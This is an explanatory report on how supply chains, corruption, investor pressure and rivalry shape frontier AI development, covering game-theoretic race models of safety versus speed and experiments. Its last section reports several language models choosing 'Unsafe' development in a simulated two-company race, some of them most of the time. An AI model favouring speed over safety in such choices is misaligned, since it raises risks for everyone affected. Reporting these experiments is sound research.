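# How corruption, economic pressure and state rivalry shape who builds advanced AI and how fast

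## What does an organisation need to build advanced AI, and where can politics intervene?

A small group of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They train models, which are programs that learn to write, reason or produce images as computers adjust billions of internal numbers using vast collections of examples. Organisations that train models among the most capable are called frontier developers. The best known is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

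Every frontier AI developer needs chips, money, electricity, land, specialists and legal permission, and other people control most of these. Governments grant or refuse licences and permits, and investors decide whether to provide funding. Who builds powerful AI, and how fast, therefore depends partly on companies that fear being overtaken, shareholders who want a return, two governments that regard each other as rivals, and officials who may gain from their own decisions.

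### What a developer has to obtain

The largest need is compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. The chips are mostly accelerators, processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips, using memory from a handful of other firms and machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build.

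All this takes capital, because the spending comes years before the income. A developer can build its own data centres, as Google does, or rent them from another company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents from Google and Amazon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Anthropic has committed to pay them about $231 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity.

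For a new data centre, getting electricity on time matters more than getting it at a low price. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the United States, a year's delay would cost the site roughly $550 million, about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of its electricity would cost $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks $338 million. A site of that size can bring in nearly $200 million a month, but it earns nothing while it waits for power, and a developer that was counting on it falls behind in training its next model. The paper also estimates that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The dollar figures rest on many debatable assumptions, and frontier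 training now needs larger sites than this one, so the finding that delay matters more than price is more reliable than any single number.

Connecting to the grid causes part of the delay. Akimitsu's study of concentration along the supply chain, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection, up from less than two in 2008. Developers can shorten their own wait by installing generators on site, though those need permits too.

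Developers also need engineers who can run a training job across tens of thousands of chips. Few engineers have ever done this, and companies recruit them from all over the world, so immigration rules affect a country's AI industry. The last requirement is legal permission to build on a site, train on certain data, and sell the finished model in a given country.

Each of these inputs passes through at least one public decision.

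| Input | Public decision | What it settles | Who decides in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licence | Whether a seller may ship advanced chips to a given country or buyer | Commerce Department |
| Capital | Investment approval | Whether a foreign fund or state may take a stake in a developer or data centre | A committee of agencies under the Treasury |
| Capital, through revenue | Government contract | Whether the state becomes a customer, and on what terms | The agency that is buying |
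| Electricity and sites | Grid connection and building permits | When a data centre can start work | Utilities, grid operators, energy regulators and local authorities |
| Skilled people | Visa | Whether a foreign researcher may come and stay | State Department and Homeland Security |
| Legal permission | Regulation | What a developer must do before and after it releases a model | Congress, the states and their regulators |

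The United States has restricted chip exports since 2018, chiefly to hold back China. Governments also have blunter tools. The World Bank's *AI’s Political Impact* (2026), a chapter of its World Development Report, mentions buying a stake in a company or designating it a supply-chain risk, which can exclude it from government contracts.

Companies become more exposed to such tools once they have built a data centre. Before construction, a developer can threaten to go elsewhere. Afterwards it cannot move the data centre, and the host government can raise taxes or reopen the terms on land and power. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. Suppliers can also put pressure on governments. A country whose offices and firms depend on one supplier's AI would find it expensive to switch, so the supplier's threat to leave is credible even if unspoken.

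### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

No official register of frontier developers exists, and who makes the list depends on the measure used. Two common measures are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests, and Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers. American companies lead on both. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index in November 2026 with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Earlier that month, Souissi (2026) reported in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 60, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46. These rankings change quickly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI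 Models* (2026).

Arena's rankings differ somewhat. Google, Meta and Anthropic took all of the top ten places in its overall ranking for 16–22 November, reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), and the best Chinese model, again one of Moonshot's, came 22nd. OpenAI missed that top ten but came fifth in Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, where China's Alibaba came ninth. Arena's rankings are based on users' votes, and the model users prefer may not be the most capable.

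The American developers have very different owners:

- **Google** belongs to Alphabet, a listed company.
- **Meta** is a listed company in its own right.
- **SpaceXAI**, which makes the Grok models, is one of Elon Musk's companies.
- **OpenAI** is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it, with a stake that Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts at 26 percent. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent just after a reorganisation in October 2025, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, but OpenAI has since raised another $122 billion from investors.
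- **Anthropic** is also a public benefit corporation. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which left Amazon with 14.6 percent and Google with 13.4 percent, all of it without votes. An entity that the seven founders set up holds 50.1 percent of the voting power, and a trust can appoint a majority of the board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

In China, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi are listed technology groups with large businesses outside AI. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai are younger companies that work almost entirely on AI.

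These firms have close commercial ties. Google competes with Anthropic, but also owns part of it, rents it chips and resells its models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

### Where suppliers are few

Akimitsu measured how concentrated each layer of the supply chain is, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of every supplier's percentage market share, so a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

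| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an accelerator | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium, a metal that chipmakers use | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
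| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Many firms compete to supply models, while some of the layers upstream have one supplier or very few. The figure for models is the least reliable in the table because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to models from different companies, and so leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. But the broad finding still holds on a second measure, which counts the frontier models each organisation has produced and gives an even lower index of around 490 for 2025.

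Grouping frontier models by the nationality of their developers shows the opposite trend. Akimitsu found that the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July. A government that wants a supplier outside the United States and China has hardly any options, even though a customer who dislikes one model has plenty of others to choose from.

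When few suppliers control an input, the main danger can be a cut-off rather than a high price. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise would barely affect the total, but chips that contain it cannot be made if the supply stops. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. US merger regulators cannot prevent such a ban or break up a Dutch monopoly in lithography, so governments compete for control of these parts of the supply chain with export controls and subsidies.

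Because there are few suppliers, there are also few officials who license their sales. When a developer cannot buy elsewhere, an official's approval is extremely valuable to it, so the company has a strong reason to seek that official's goodwill.

### Corruption and its neighbours

Corruption is the use of public office for private gain, whether or not anyone breaks a law. People who allege corruption often conflate it with several other things that overlap with it.

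Bribery is the exchange of something of value for an official act. Investigators in Indonesia found that officials had rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre in favour of Lintasarta, a subsidiary of the telecoms group Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, in return for kickbacks. *AI's Political Impact* reports an estimated loss to the state of 140.8 billion rupiah and says the officials were held to account.

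An official has a conflict of interest whenever their private interests could affect a public decision, even if they don't. It requires no bargain or misconduct. For example, a minister who owns shares in a chipmaker has a conflict of interest when that chipmaker applies for an export licence. Companies also use the phrase for commercial relationships that involve no public official. Anthropic uses it in its share prospectus to describe its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors.

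Favouritism means giving contracts, licences or money to a firm for its political ties rather than its merits. A government shows favouritism if it gives a computing contract to the weaker bidder because that bidder's founder campaigned for the president, even if no official takes any money. *AI's Political Impact* cites research from several countries finding that politically connected firms tend to survive, while industries with a larger share of them have lower growth and productivity. This is a correlation from the wider economy, and it may or may not apply to AI.

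Regulatory capture is slower and usually harder to blame on anyone. Rules or their enforcement come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. For example, an agency with no experts of its own might let developers write the safety tests they must pass. The risk is plausible in AI because the technology changes quickly and officials often rely on the companies to explain it.

Lobbying is the attempt to persuade officials, and it is lawful within disclosure rules. A developer lobbies, for example, when it sends its engineers to tell a senator that a bill would not work. Lobbying can lead to capture, but it can also give officials accurate information. By the World Bank's count, the number of firms that lobby on AI-related issues in the United States nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025. This count is loose because it covers science, computing and manufacturing as a whole, and includes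 a firm twice if it lobbies on two issues.

### Three questions for any claim of corruption

In most allegations in this field, a company enriches an official or the official's family, and the official then does something that helps the company. Three questions help to judge these allegations.

1. Was there a private benefit?
2. Was there a favourable decision?
3. Would the decision have been different without the benefit?

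Documents can often answer the first two questions. Share registers, financial disclosures and court filings show who received what, and governments publish many of their decisions. The third is much harder to answer because it concerns a course of events that never took place.

The order of events alone cannot show whether a benefit bought a decision. Suppose a developer applies for an export licence in March, invests in a company belonging to the minister's family in May, and receives the licence in July. This looks like a purchase and may have been one. But the minister may have argued for such exports for years, or the ministry may have relaxed its policy for every applicant in June. The developer may also have expected to get the licence anyway and invested because it wanted friends in a country where it was about to do business. A benefit that arrives after the decision may still have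 bought it, if it was promised beforehand.

Comparing approval rates for firms that did and didn't give the minister's family a benefit reveals more about its effect than checking whether payment came before the licence. Suppose the two groups are otherwise alike, and the ministry approves all 100 applications from firms that gave something. If it also approves 90 of every 100 from firms that gave nothing, the benefit changed the outcome in about ten of the hundred cases. If it approves only 10 of every 100 from those firms, the benefit changed about ninety. The order of payment and licence is the same in both scenarios, so it can't distinguish between them.

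Real cases seldom allow such a count, because only a few firms apply for anything on this scale and no two applications are quite alike. The remaining evidence is more circumstantial. It includes whether officials overruled their own staff or skipped a usual step, whether rivals without ties got the same terms, and whether the official had taken the same position before any money was in prospect. Messages or testimony about the actual reasons for the decision would be better evidence, but they rarely come out quickly.

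A "no" to the third question does not excuse misconduct. An official who takes money for a licence he would have granted anyway has still taken a bribe, even though the money did not change who got the chips. If the evidence cannot settle the question, the misconduct may be proven while its effect on AI development remains unknown.

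## Why would rival developers go faster than they would choose together?

Competition alone can make developers move faster than any of them wants, even if every official is honest. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

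An executive risks nothing by making such statements. Economists have therefore built models of when a profit-seeking developer really would prefer a joint slowdown, and why it might race anyway. Racing means developing as fast as possible because a rival may otherwise get ahead, while pacing means developing more slowly so that safety work can catch up.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Much of this work goes back to a short model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

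The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity here can represent anything a team would lose if a rival won, even if the teams don't dislike each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and uses a similar quantity called the winner's advantage.

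Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose n teams all choose safety s, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams n or their enmity e increases, and rises with μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking.

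Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

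Knowing how capable the teams are raises the danger, because a team can then judge when a risk is worth taking. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, a small cut in safety so rarely changes who wins that neither makes one. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts safety. When every team's capability is known to all, the strongest team cuts safety whenever the second is close behind.

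However, if skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. An extra team can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the strongest of many teams is rarely weak.

The model's one large gap for this question is that each team chooses only once, so no team can slow down, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't.

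### When would both developers rather slow down?

Many people describe the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, as a prisoner's dilemma. In this view, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this. If the view were right, no promise to slow down would last without someone to enforce it.

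*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that why rival developers go faster than they would choose together depends on how dangerous racing is. It models two developers, each of which chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest possible) and can change it at any time. A developer's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities.

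The safety threshold advances separately from the frontier, at a constant speed g that is slower than full-speed development. It might represent the state of research on controlling AI, or how well institutions have prepared. There is no danger while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, does not fall as the frontier pulls further ahead, and may rise. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits, whichever of them caused it.

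Before any disaster, a developer's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival's capability does. If both advance at full speed, each developer's profit grows at α − β.

Joint pacing and joint racing are easy to compare if both developers start exactly at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ a year. Suppose both pace forever at speed g. They face no danger, and their profits grow at g(α − β). With a discount rate r, a profit stream that starts at 1 a year is then worth

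1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race forever, their profits grow faster, but each year may be the last. That possibility works like extra discounting, and the stream is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing, so pacing is worthwhile when the hazard is at least that large. If the hazard rises with distance, the same condition applies to the *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

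Suppose α − β is 0.2 a year and g is 0.5. The condition then holds when the effective hazard is at least 10 percent a year. At a discount rate of 30 percent, pacing is worth 5 times the current annual profit. Racing is worth 6.7 times that profit at a hazard of 5 percent, 5 times at 10 percent, and 4 times at 15 percent.

Two developers that cared only about their own profits would agree to race at any risk of disaster below 10 percent a year, a level that makes a disaster about 63 percent likely over a decade. The pace that developers would choose together can therefore be much faster than the public would want. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted the losses to everyone else.

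### Why both can prefer pacing and still race

The 10 percent condition compares two outcomes but does not show which one the developers will reach. To work that out, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each developer's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold. They find two cutoffs. The lower is the one in the condition above, and the higher is (1 − g)α, which does not depend on β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the cutoffs are 10 and 25 percent a year.

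| Effective hazard | In this example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 10% a year | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 10% to 25% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 25% a year | Pacing only |

The higher cutoff comes from the case where one developer leads and is at the threshold, while its rival races from behind regardless of what the leader does. If the leader slows from full speed to g, it gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth and avoids the danger until the rival catches up. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not it slows, so β does not affect its choice. The leader therefore gains from slowing down alone only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. The cutoff is lower when both slow down, because each developer also gains from the other's restraint.

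Between the cutoffs, both developers prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In the example, at a hazard of 15 percent, pacing would be worth a quarter more to each developer than racing. This coordination problem is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because once both are pacing, neither wants to break away if it expects the other to respond. The algebra doesn't show which equilibrium real players would reach, so researchers have turned to experiments.

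Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain because it narrows the speed advantage of racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff in the example falls from 10 to 4 percent. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work moves at almost full speed, if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

The outcome also depends on where the frontier starts. If it is already far above the threshold, both developers keep racing even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much and would itself be dangerous. Both developers in the model know exactly where the threshold is, but nobody knows where the real one is or whether developers have passed it.

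### Does greater danger slow a race?

Danger favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds that the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on when players deploy AGI. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy. The first to succeed takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both. Because both bear the same loss whoever deploys first, that loss cancels out when a player compares deploying first with coming second.

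Tan uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because the expected value of deployment falls but no one is made to wait. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with human values, exceeds the advantage of being first. Players in that model choose before the race begins, while Tan's players are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate.

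These models differ mainly in whether one side's restraint can reduce the danger. If a rival will deploy regardless, holding back gives no protection, and Tan's conclusion is hard to avoid. If the rival may slow down in response, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a higher hazard gives both sides a reason to stop. Tan's result also depends on the loser getting roughly nothing. The AI market in late 2026 looks different, since several companies overtake one another within weeks and customers are free to switch.

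A rival can respond only to a slowdown that it can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, two developers each choose when to stop and cannot restart. If each sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, development goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than a developer would go if it kept wrongly expecting its rival to stop soon. If news of a stop travels very slowly, one equilibrium is for both to keep racing until disaster.

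Whether developers stop also depends on how much they trust each other. If each thinks it likely enough that its rival is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately is possible, but faster detection can at first make it harder. Each developer is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop, and it loses little by waiting if it will find out quickly. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes possible again.

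"Transparency" therefore covers two kinds of knowledge with different effects. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a one-shot race, developers take more risks when they know how strong their rivals are. Finding out promptly that a rival has slowed can help both developers slow down, although it doesn't always help. Rules that make developers reveal hidden capabilities would provide some of both kinds of knowledge.

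### How much faster?

Unlike the models so far, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates a speed in months, for three developers in a "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer chooses a research share, the percentage of its compute that it uses to make models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. In the contest, developers compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by the same factor.

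The hazard externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others. If three equal developers each have a third of the industry's value at stake, each counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds.

Slower research delays the end of the takeoff period by less than one might expect, because a developer's compute keeps growing in the meantime. Let x be the research share, K the developer's total compute, and F its capability, which runs from 0 to 1 over the period. Gan assumes that capability grows at the rate

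dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK).

Here φ(F) is research productivity, which rises with capability because AI helps do the research. Because of the square root, quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace.

To find the arrival date T, divide both sides by φ(F) and add them up over the whole period. The left-hand side gives a total that depends only on the technology, so it is the same for every research share. On the right, compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve, and the total is a constant times √x × (2^(T/12) − 1). Setting this equal to the total for developers that use 50 percent and arrive after 18 months gives

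2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1),

with x in percent. Now halve the research share to 25 percent. The term 2^(18/12) is 2.828, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.828. Multiplying by √2 gives 2.586, and adding 1 gives 3.586. T is 12 times the base-2 logarithm of 3.586, or 22.1 months, so halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months.

In Gan's calibration, three racing developers use half their compute for research, finish in 18 months, and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule, which limits all the developers at once, would maximise their joint payoff by holding each to 0.06 percent of its compute for research. They would then finish in 69 months and face a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

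If compute really doubled every six months, it would grow almost 2,900-fold in 69 months, and even a 0.06 percent share would then be more than all the compute the developer had at the start. The long delay depends heavily on this growth continuing. A common rule that could add at most 12 months would achieve much less, with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### The contest and the hazard externality

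Gan explains the difference between 18 and 69 months by how much hazard an extra month of delay must remove for a developer to accept it. Under a common rule, the industry loses only the discount on later profits when it waits, 0.25 percent a month. A developer that slows alone also loses ground to its rivals, which raises its loss to 2.75 percent a month. Because it counts only a third of the hazard it removes, the extra month must remove three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before the developer will wait.

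Switching off each force separately gives four cases. The 37 months in the second row follow from the arrival formula.

| Forces at work | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
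| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The share of the danger due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts it to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard will chase any advantage from speed three times as hard.

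The result also depends on how dangerous full-speed development is. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, an average of 44 percent. At that level of risk, the hazard externality matters slightly more on average than the contest.

Gan takes two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both are judgments about a scenario. Gan also assumes the research share of 50 percent, then sets the sensitivity of the contest so that racing developers would choose exactly that share. At that sensitivity, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to reward speed if developers raced that fast,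 but it cannot prove that they race or that the prize is their reason.

For some plausible inputs, no strength of contest makes half of all compute the equilibrium choice. This happens if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, below that limit. But those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe should be higher if one occurs.

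Gan also leaves out the benefits to consumers, who would wait longer for better AI models at a slower pace, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people who own no part of any developer. So 69 months is the pace that would suit three companies, and the best pace for society could be faster or slower.

### More competitors

An additional competitor usually makes the race faster and more dangerous. In Gan's baseline, two developers use 11 percent of their compute for research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three developers use 50 percent and face a 75 percent chance. With four, research takes all the compute not reserved for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. Each newcomer is another rival to take business from, and it leaves every developer with a smaller share of the hazard to consider.

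This calculation spreads a fixed amount of hazard over more developers. If every newcomer adds its own hazard instead, each developer may respond by doing less research. Total risk still rises in every case Gan tries, from one developer to five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In its model, developers divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies shift some from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

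Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for companies when their number exceeds a critical threshold, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the danger when the number of companies is below the same threshold and increase it when the number is above.

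Including the model of Armstrong and colleagues, there are now three different models in which more competitors generally mean more danger, apart from the exceptions already mentioned. Their agreement is some evidence for the pattern, but all three assume that speed comes at the expense of safety and that being first brings a special reward. Gan's contest, for example, counts only the arrival date, so it leaves out rivals that compete by offering safer models.

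### What one developer can do alone

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful about restraint by a single company. If it can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off, according to UChicago Harris.

Gan finds a much weaker response. When one of three developers cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A milder cut, to 10 percent, achieves 30 percent of the reduction that a common limit at that level would.

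In Gan's model, rivals speed up in response to a small act of restraint when the prize is small compared with what a developer keeps whether or not it wins. The baseline case is exactly at the threshold, so a small change by one developer brings no response. Gan also assumes that developers choose one research share for the whole period, which prevents them from rewarding a rival for slowing down or punishing it for breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh let developers respond to each other over time, so one developer's slowdown can lead to lasting joint pacing if the other is ready to follow.

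Open publication can slow the race without a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would too, because each developer's research would bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion. Gan shows that developers would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

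This result holds only if publication is complete and immediate. A developer that publishes after a delay keeps a temporary head start, and research it never publishes gives it a private reason to speed up again. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

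## Do people and companies behave as the race models predict?

The race models assume that players know the odds and choose their best response to each other. Researchers have tested a simple version of such a race on human volunteers and AI models. The companies' record includes both weakened safety pledges and several pauses in 2026.

### Paid volunteers in a two-company race

In an experiment published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players chose at the same moment between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each choice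 also earned points:

| Own choice | Points if the rival chose Safe | Points if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race, but losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair.

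The players did not know when the race would end. From the fifth round on, the computer stopped the game after each round with probability 0.2, which gives nine rounds on average. If players had known which round was last, they could have chosen Unsafe in it without fearing a response.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, if both players always choose Safe, each gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize but has a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and can expect about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 6.8. As in the race models, each player is tempted to cut safety a little, and both do badly if neither holds back.

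Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the two higher levels, which showed no difference. They added the 10 percent level later, and the gap between it and the others is modest. To measure general attitude to risk, they had each player pick one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a risky bet. The choice did not predict how often players chose Unsafe.

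The rival's last move mattered more. The table shows the results of the experiment's fullest statistical model as probabilities, for a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe.

| What changes | Chance of choosing Unsafe | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | – |
| The rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 65% | Strong (p = 0.002) |
| The player is one step further behind, after both chose Safe | 57% | Borderline (p = 0.048) |
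| Maximum risk is 60% instead of 10% | 47% | Not significant |
| Maximum risk is 90% instead of 10% | 45% | Not significant |
| The player picked the next bolder gamble | 49% | Not significant |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support. The effect of falling behind loses significance (p = 0.113) when the model leaves out players' first-round choices. It also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and players who are further ahead are somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The response to the rival's last move is more robust, although it narrowly misses significance in the preregistered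 analysis. The researchers describe all these patterns as exploratory associations because a player's position in the race results from earlier choices, not random assignment.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of a population in which players copy strategies that earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at standard settings, the model predicts players will choose Unsafe 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent of the time when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. The volunteers' choices shifted far less sharply, and the model fits them best when it includes a lot of random behaviour. The volunteers responded to each other much as a race model would predict, but they barely responded to the level of danger.

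### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including both researchers who ran the first experiment, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Three Gemini models chose it 73 to 83 percent of the time. The human average was 56 percent.

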